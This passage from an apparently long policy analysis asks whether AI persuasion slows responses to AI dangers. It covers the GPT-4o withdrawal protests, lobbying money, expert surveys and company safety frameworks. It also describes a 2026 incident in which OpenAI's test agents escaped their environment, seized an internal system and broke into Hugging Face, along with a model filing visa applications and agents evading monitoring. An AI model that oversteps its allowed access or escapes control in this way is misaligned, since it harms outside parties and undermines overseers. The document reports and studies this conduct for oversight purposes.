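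Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore it for subscribers. By 12 August every paying user had it back. Of these cases, this one has the best-documented link between protest and reversal, because the person who made the decision publicly gave the protest as the reason.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o persuaded people to protest its removal. Nobody has shown that it asked users to defend it or argued against being removed. Many of the complaints would have made sense for any product that customers had paid for, built habits around and lost overnight. Altman called the abrupt removal a mistake, according to *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*.

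Attachment probably did strengthen the protest, though. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than to earlier technology, and that it made him uneasy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. GPT-4o also flattered its users in most of the conversations that Frantzi and colleagues recorded. A system that people feel close to can gain defenders without trying to persuade anybody. This is a milder version of Barnes's scenario of a companion that is "afraid" of shutdown.

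The GPT-4o case shows how fast such pressure can work. OpenAI reversed the withdrawal in five days and kept the model available to ChatGPT subscribers for another six months, until February 2026. OpenAI's reason for the withdrawal wasn't a danger, so the reversal wasn't a failed response to a warning, and the company pauses of 2026 had different causes. A company that had to remove a popular model for safety reasons might face the same protest, but it would have a better argument for refusing to bring it back, and some of the protesters would accept that argument.

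### Money for and against AI laws

Humans have done most of the persuasion over American AI laws in 2025 and 2026, funded by people with an interest in the result. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with support from parts of the technology industry. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It argues for a single national framework instead of differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's law on advanced AI. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action,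 a group that backs AI safeguards.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, including much smaller fines, and it takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months after it passed. Companies had lobbied against it, but Hochul also wanted a law closer to California's, and the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. Lobbying plausibly accounts for some of those months, but how many is unknown.

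### What AI would add

Chatbots would probably add little to a large fund's power to win votes, because few people start a conversation with them and more money doesn't remove that limit. At the prices Chen and colleagues estimated, a nationwide chatbot campaign would cost less than $5 million, which a $100 million fund could easily afford.

The same limit applies to letters. Suppose CiviClick had invited its half a million contacts to talk to a persuasive chatbot, and just under 1% had accepted, the rate Chen and colleagues found. That would be about 4,400 conversations. If each made the person 19.7 percentage points more likely to write, as in the best petition experiment, the campaign would gain fewer than 900 letters. Ordinary outreach produced 20,000, if they were genuine. Forgery takes even less effort, and one student submitted 7.7 million fake comments in 2017.

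Language models can increase the attention that agency staff must give each letter. The FCC could set aside millions of comments because they contained no argument, but a model can give every forged comment its own reasons, local details and questions about the text of the rule. American agencies generally have to respond to significant points that the public raises, or risk losing in court. If only 1% of 20,000 letters raised a distinct point, staff would have 200 points to answer, and a court might later ask about any they missed. Answering them would add a fixed delay, which does the most damage when the warning interval is short.

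The same technology can shorten that work. An agency could use a model to group letters that make the same point, and a small organisation with a true warning and no lobbyists could use one to write a single comment that staff have to take seriously. Staff would still need to check the groups, because they could miss an unusual but correct objection if the model put it with routine ones.

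## What followed the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, something close to the imagined January test happened. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was a clear warning about AI cyberattacks, and companies and governments had to decide how to respond. Their reactions are a natural test of whether a warning leads to a response. The test is crude because nobody can observe the same months without chatbots, lobbyists or an election.

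### Warning signs before the break-in

The earliest signs appeared inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

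On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal system, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route, and between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, before the company knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating a new alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. The two companies then realised that they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI said so publicly on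 21 July.

The June alert came 14 days before the break-in began and 23 days before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

The first of the four stages of a response worked reasonably well in June. The tool raised the alarm, and staff found the source. The second stage, agreement, failed because staff mistook the activity for a side effect of a test. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response also didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone talked the staff out of acting, so agreement can fail without persuasion.

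Hugging Face used AI agents in its investigation to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to an open model that it could run itself.

### Days from warning to response

The table counts from 21 July, when the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible. Counting from Hugging Face's disclosure would add five days to each figure.

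| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a bill on shutting down AI systems | 2 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack | 4 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 28 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings | 36 |
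| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls on the industry to pace its progress | 53 |
| 29 September | Six company heads sign a voluntary accord with President Trump | 70 |
| 9 October | The White House tells AI companies that they must report incidents | 80 |
| 14 October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
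| 31 December | Deadline for companies to hire outside safety auditors | 163 |

OpenAI took four days to stop using the AI model, and the federal government took 80 days to impose its first general requirement on AI companies. The comparison makes OpenAI look a little better than it should, since a company needs nobody's agreement to switch off its own model, and OpenAI had let the tests continue in June. But the difference fits the simple model, which suggested that a company restricts itself within weeks, while an institution that has to make a rule takes longer.

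The fastest response in the table has had the least effect so far. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee on 26 November, 126 days later. It might not have covered the break-in that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others.

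The accord of 29 September commits companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee. The Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the target date for the committee's first meeting, 194 days after OpenAI's announcement. Trump called the accord morally binding, but companies can break it without legal penalty.

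The FTC's consumer-protection inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can't have started the inquiry, though it may have sped it up. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. The formal demands to the companies came in October, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

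Congress had passed no law on the subject by early December. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals that were under discussion by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

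The strongest of the three, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government testers inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft that week, those measures would have taken effect in mid-2028.

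### Incidents that governments heard about late

On 8 October Anthropic told the US State Department that during testing one of its models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one in May. The notice came more than four months after the May application. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the department processed none of the applications and that the model compromised no government system.

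The government then reacted within a day. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI) said that reporting and fixing such incidents was now an obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement named no penalties. Trump had announced the force only on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, so it may already have been planning the requirement. A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had begun work and was again telling companies to report incidents.

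Australia had a similar delay. An AI agent accessed Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September.

The Australian government lost time because it was told late, not because officials misread a warning or a chatbot talked them out of acting on one. Persuasion could have caused the delay only by influencing someone who knew about the access and could have reported it, and nothing suggests that it did. A duty to report within days, like the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act, would do more for such cases than any defence against persuasion, though it would not help where the company itself hasn't noticed.

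OpenAI may never have sent some other notices. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger number covers episodes during testing and isn't a count of successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations.

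According to the same complaint, an agent got out of its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI still lacked the kind of automatic trigger that removes the loss in the simple model. But two hours is far less than the 23 days it took to understand the June alert, which suggests that the company had learned from the July warning.

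### One break-in, several lessons

OpenAI, Hugging Face, the outside investigators and California all accept that OpenAI's agents broke in, but they disagree about why it happened and what to do about it.

OpenAI changed its interpretation of the break-in. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called it an unprecedented cyber incident, said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving their test, and invited defenders to apply for access to its cyber tools. By September, OpenAI had explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem but now saw it as a misalignment problem, in which models resort to forbidden means to finish hard tasks.

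Fixing a security problem means repairing the software that let the agents out, while fixing misalignment means changing how OpenAI trains its models, which takes longer. The company made software repairs on 5 and 6 July, and the agents found another way out within two days.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own computers before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety would come from openness and broad access to AI. That is a reasonable conclusion after a week in which commercial models refused to help his staff, but it also suits the company, whose business is hosting open models.

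California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the foreseeable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety, not science fiction, according to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made a thorough and transparent effort to understand the problem, and pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its new safeguards.

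Others thought OpenAI might be exaggerating. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) raised both possibilities two days after the announcement, when the FBI was declining to comment. But one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Politicians and campaigners were divided over restraining AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for restraint in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing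 AI's worst harms* reports that a new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all development of the most advanced models.

Trump, by contrast, favoured "self-policing" and opposed anything that might hold back an industry he considers vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries. His Justice Department set up its own task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

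Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes this as part of an attempt to improve AI's poor public image. The order is an open attempt by a person, rather than an AI, to influence how people read warnings about AI.

### What caused the delays

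Late disclosure explains much of the slow response, including the months before the State Department and the Australian government heard anything. It explains less of the delay in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told the public within a day of discovering the connection. Most of that delay came from OpenAI's failure to understand its June alert. Late disclosure also doesn't explain why Congress had passed nothing by December, since legislators could read about the break-in from July.

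The evidence on commercial interest is suggestive but incomplete. Bonta's claim that OpenAI put growth before safety remains an allegation. In its technical report, OpenAI describes what staff did on 27 June and 7 July and gives no commercial reason for either decision, but a company would have little incentive to volunteer one.

OpenAI also set the terms of the outside inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company asked METR, the evaluation organisation that Barnes founded, and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That left out the June alert and the takeover of an internal system that staff found on 5 July. The public knows about both because OpenAI disclosed them. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents'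 behavior* objected to the restrictions and wanted the law to require independent investigations of serious incidents, with the sort of access that America's transport safety investigators get.

Yet self-interest doesn't predict behaviour very well here. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower pace, which might cost their companies money. The accord could also reflect self-interest, however, since an unenforceable agreement puts little burden on them and may head off a law. The political funds described earlier were already lobbying on AI laws a year before the break-in, so their spending was not a reaction to it.

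Political conviction is easier to document, because the people who held up binding rules said publicly why they opposed them. Trump's opposition to state AI laws was well known before July 2026, and the Republicans who controlled Congress had mostly focused on supporting innovation, so nobody needed to persuade them to wait. Trump's administration still made incident reporting mandatory when a model's visa applications reached one of its own departments.

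Ordinary institutional disagreements also played a part. Supporters of new rules hadn't agreed whether federal law should override stronger state laws, or whether Congress needed a special committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) mentions a report that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special committee because it would take power from their own.

These accounts contain almost no evidence of AI persuasion. None describes an AI system whose arguments led an official or a company to wait. In a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

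In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. These polls are indirect evidence that if anyone was using chatbots to calm the public about AI, they weren't very successful. Without a comparable poll from before July, though, nobody can say whether such efforts kept concern from rising further.

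The break-in seemed to persuade some people to act. Hashim and colleagues describe politicians moving within a few months from vague statements to detailed bills, one with a Republican sponsor. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that no event would be clear enough to change anything. They could reply that none of the bills had become law.

### Influence that would leave no trace

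The lack of evidence that AI persuasion affected society's response means little, because most such evidence would not be visible. Suppose a legislative aide asked an AI assistant in August how worried she should be about the break-in, and its answer persuaded her to give the subject lower priority. The conversation would be private, and she might not remember it or connect it with what she did. The incident reports and news stories from these months wouldn't mention it.

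The *Corporate Loyalty* audit found that OpenAI's models lean slightly towards the company. This makes such an answer plausible, though the audit doesn't isolate questions about Hugging Face. Machine-written letters to Congress would be just as hard to detect, since legislators' offices already fail to recognise them.

Influence on overseers would be even harder to detect, because people used AI to find out what AI had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and relied partly on AI systems. In a thread on X that The Code archived, someone who appears to be one of the investigators wrote that the team had no strong reason to think those systems would deliberately sabotage the inquiry. This is fairly reassuring, but it is a judgement about the tools, and the same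 person expected such oversight to become harder. Hugging Face's reconstruction also depended on an AI system's reading of the logs.

The timing of the responses can't show whether persuasion slowed them either. Congress passed no federal law in the roughly four and a half months between OpenAI's announcement and 4 December. If it had a 1.9% chance of acting each month, like the faster regulators in the simple model, the probability of no law in that time would be about 92%. If persuasion had halved that monthly chance, the probability would be about 96%. An observer who saw only that Congress had not acted could hardly tell the two cases apart. Even if the monthly chance were 20%, the probability of no law would be 37% without persuasion and 62% with it, and a single case could easily turn out either way.

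Researchers could learn more by saving each leading chatbot's answers about an incident on the day it becomes public and every week after, then comparing them with outside investigators' findings. Companies could record which AI summaries their on-call staff read before deciding whether to stop a test. These records would not prove that persuasion caused a delay. People seldom keep them, and it is already too late to collect most of them for July 2026.

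## What experts, developers and regulators judge

The events of 2026 can't show whether persuasion slowed anyone's response, so the next best evidence is the judgement of people who study AI or write rules for it. Many of them take persuasion seriously, but few have asked how much time it takes away from responding to other dangers.

### Expert surveys

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their forecasts and calls the survey the largest of its kind. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, 79% of respondents said manipulation of public opinion deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 86% for misinformation such as deepfakes and 73% for authoritarian misuse.

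Respondents could express concern about everything on the list, so these figures don't show that researchers would rank manipulation above other dangers. The survey also came well before the experiments in which AI out-persuaded canvassers and champion debaters.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. Each of the 272 experts had to choose the three of 24 risks they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, then power centralisation with 23.5%, and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a basic picture of the facts, got 21.6%.

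If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have got 12.5%. Disinformation got clearly more than that, but no risk came close to a majority. If all 272 experts answered, only about 13 fewer people chose disinformation than chose the top risk.

In the study, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth for severity, which only experts in that risk rated. The researchers suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more salient, or that the severity scale misses something experts care about. The second explanation would fit a risk that makes other harms more likely. For example, if an official misjudges a cyber warning because she relied on a chatbot, most people would record the damage as a cyberattack.

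The public shares specialists' concern about false information. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed the public and people who work on AI. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns, as it was in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. Only 33% of the practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact.

All of these questions concern direct harm from persuasion or false information. The closest estimates of persuasion's effect on other dangers are still the guesses that Barnes made in 2021 and Kokotajlo made in 2020. Eight specialists disagreed sharply about how far persuasion would lead people to weaken controls on AI, according to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), which the research organisation FAR.AI published in September.

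### How official documents classify persuasion

Several AI developers publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and say what the company will do if a model acquires them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own standard for the most severe risks. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

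The EU code's four main risk categories are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025) used the same four in a template framework for developers. The table compares these documents with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Document | What persuasion counts for | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
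| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Nothing, since OpenAI removed it in April 2025 | No trigger | OpenAI relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Its own harm, such as election interference | Signs of misuse after release, with no capability tiers | Monitoring, investigation and possibly further safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | Its own harm, as a form of misuse | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Safeguards and tighter security |
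| EU code, as METR applies its categories | Its own harm to society | A developer finds the risk unacceptable | Safeguards |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Its own harm and weaker oversight | No trigger, because it reviews evidence | Advice on gaps in research |

Anthropic has come closer to treating persuasion as a threat to safeguards. Levy and colleagues point out that its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists social engineering (tricking people into giving access or approval) as a possible contributor to several of the main risks. But the report covers only one model, and listing a risk factor does not commit the company to testing for it or acting on it.

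### Why OpenAI dropped the category

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. The others were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All four were rated on a scale from low to critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi's blog post on the later version, quotes the old definition of critical persuasion, which required content strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action.

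The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

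OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, without saying which one it failed. It may well be the last, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because most propaganda works slowly and other people can answer it. But the argument about warning intervals concerns a different harm. If persuasion delays a restriction until anyone can download a dangerous model, nobody can undo the release. Severity is also easier to establish for a cyberattack that a delay made possible than for a change in opinion.

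OpenAI already accepts this kind of reasoning elsewhere in the framework. Its "research categories" include capabilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked dangers. One of them, "Undermining Safeguards", covers deception and sabotage by a model. If a model capable of these is also highly capable in a tracked category, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would still work. In the entry on cyberattack, OpenAI also warns that a model able to get past monitoring could compromise the company's ability to deal with all other risks.

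OpenAI's list of research categories also omits persuasion. Some persuasion could still fall under them, since "Long-range Autonomy" includes successful social engineering by a model acting alone. But these categories are about protecting OpenAI's own safeguards, so they don't cover an assistant whose answers lead a legislator to postpone a hearing.

Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from acting.

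### Where OpenAI put persuasion instead

OpenAI said in its announcement of the change that it would handle persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and the Model Spec, its public document on how it wants its models to behave.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports new guidance on supporting human oversight. Users and developers can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because the user would probably like to hear it.

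That last rule is aimed at the kind of sycophancy that could reassure a hesitant official. However, it describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company says its current models don't fully do so. The Model Spec also has no threshold at which OpenAI must stop a release. A campaign could openly ask for one-sided arguments against a restriction without breaking the rule on perspective, though it might break the limits on lobbying.

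OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover manipulation, partly because it includes much smaller harms. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories of risk. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release is often better than testing them beforehand.

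This is a reasonable view of influence operations, because the harm depends on who uses a model and how many people they reach. It is less convincing for an ordinary assistant that makes a danger sound milder than it is, since there is no misuse for monitors to detect. A company also cannot monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

OpenAI may still change its approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security, but not persuasion.

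### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is a point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The new level's definition, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts".

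*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, explains that each level in the framework has its own mitigation approach and recommended security. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the framework, a company body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release.

Google DeepMind's framework puts manipulation under misuse, with weapons and cyberattack. A separate part on misalignment has a level for stealth and situational awareness, abilities a model would need to evade its overseers. The company therefore treats manipulation mainly as something people do to other people with a model. Still, an official deciding how to answer a warning is in a high-stakes context, so the company could, without changing its definition, test for manipulation in that situation.

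In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level exploratory. Its tests measure how often a model attempts manipulation and how well the manipulation works, using the method that Akbulut and colleagues applied to finance, health and public policy.

### For and against a separate threshold

A threshold for persuasion needs a test that separates dangerous models from others, and existing tests don't do that well. All six models tested in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had success rates of at least 82%, but the average size of the shift varied much more, from 2.69 for GPT-5.2 to 5.21 for Gemini 3 Pro. A threshold based on success rates would include all six, while one based on the size of the shift would need a reason for its cutoff.

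The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that realistic tests of manipulation raise ethical problems, because researchers would have to manipulate people who don't expect it. It also describes a shift in research from misleading mass messages towards subtler influence, such as sycophancy and emotional exploitation. Tens of millions of people report using AI companions, and a single short conversation can't measure how these companions influence them.

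A threshold could also restrict useful persuasion. A model good at correcting conspiracy beliefs would probably be good at spreading them, and a safety organisation explaining a true warning needs the same ability. According to the report, researchers don't yet know whether AI is equally capable of creating true and false beliefs.

If no one tracks a capability, it can grow without anyone having to explain how they will respond. Setting a threshold for it would make companies test regularly and publish the results, and a rising trend would be a warning. This would be especially useful for persuasion, since people may be worse at judging the evidence once strongly persuasive systems are common.

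OpenAI is partly right about society's role, because no company can make voters careful or give regulators more staff. But defence against cyberattacks also depends on people outside the company, and OpenAI still sets its own thresholds for that risk and promises to help others improve their defences.

### A threshold measured in lost time

If persuasion matters mainly because it delays the response to other dangers, the threshold should depend on how much delay it causes. To apply this in the simple model, suppose that the chance of a response without persuasion is 20% a month, and that a regulator decides persuasion may not lower the chance of responding in time by more than five percentage points in any domain.

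With a six-month warning interval, the chance of responding in time is 74%, so the lowest acceptable chance is about 69%. The equivalent undisturbed interval is:

ln(1 − 0.688) ÷ ln(0.8) ≈ 5.2 months

Under the limit, persuasion can therefore take away at most 0.8 months, or 13% of the interval. With a 24-month interval, the chance can fall from 99.5% to 94.5%, which is equivalent to having 13 undisturbed months. Persuasion can then take away up to 11 months, or 46% of the interval.

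The same chatbot could therefore be acceptable when the most urgent danger is two years away and unacceptable once a rival's progress cuts that to six months. A persuasion threshold would have to tighten whenever the shortest warning interval in any other domain shrank. Google DeepMind's level and OpenAI's old scale describe what a model can do to people's beliefs, so neither would tighten in response.

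A limit for each company wouldn't be enough either. Three companies' assistants could each slow the response by 10%, within the 13% limit for a six-month interval, but if the effects multiplied, together they would slow it by about 27% (1 − 0.9³). A government or a shared testing body would have to measure the combined effect.

Nobody can apply such a threshold yet, because no experiment has measured how much persuasion slows an institution. The experiment proposed earlier, with panels of officials, would provide a first estimate. Until someone runs it, any threshold would be as arbitrary as the five points in this example.

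### Responses fixed in advance

The argument's other implication is that agreeing on a response beforehand leaves less to argue about once a warning arrives. This is easier to put into practice because it doesn't require anyone to measure persuasion. OpenAI's rules for cyberattack already partly work this way. A model at the "High" level can't go on sale until it has adequate safeguards. At "Critical", the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level.

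OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools. By 18 August it had paused a significant number of workloads that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and let the others continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. The company had therefore acted more than three weeks before confirming the rating, although the Hugging Face break-in was also a reason to tighten security.

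The August announcement described an even stricter rule for incidents during training and testing. If a monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue, as the sheriff at Oroville did when he asked for a reason not to evacuate. Under this rule, staff who mistook the June alert for a side effect would have had to prove that it was one.

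But these rules leave several openings for persuasion. OpenAI uses both test results and what it calls holistic judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Someone who wanted to weaken a safeguard would need to convince only a few people that those conditions held.

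The company can also rewrite its rules. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. When Astra reached that level, the company was still applying the 2025 definition.

Reviews on a fixed schedule may be too slow. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. That could be all the time there is to act on a warning, though a serious incident can prompt an earlier update.

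None of the definitions in these documents measures persuasion by how much it shortens the time to respond to dangers in other domains. Companies have set fixed responses, but they justify them by the severity of the danger and apply them only to their own models. OpenAI could add persuasion of its own staff to "Undermining Safeguards" with a short amendment, which would cover one of the three routes by which persuasion might shorten a warning interval. The other two routes, through the public and through organised opposition, lead to agencies and legislatures, and only governments can decide in advance how those bodies will respond.
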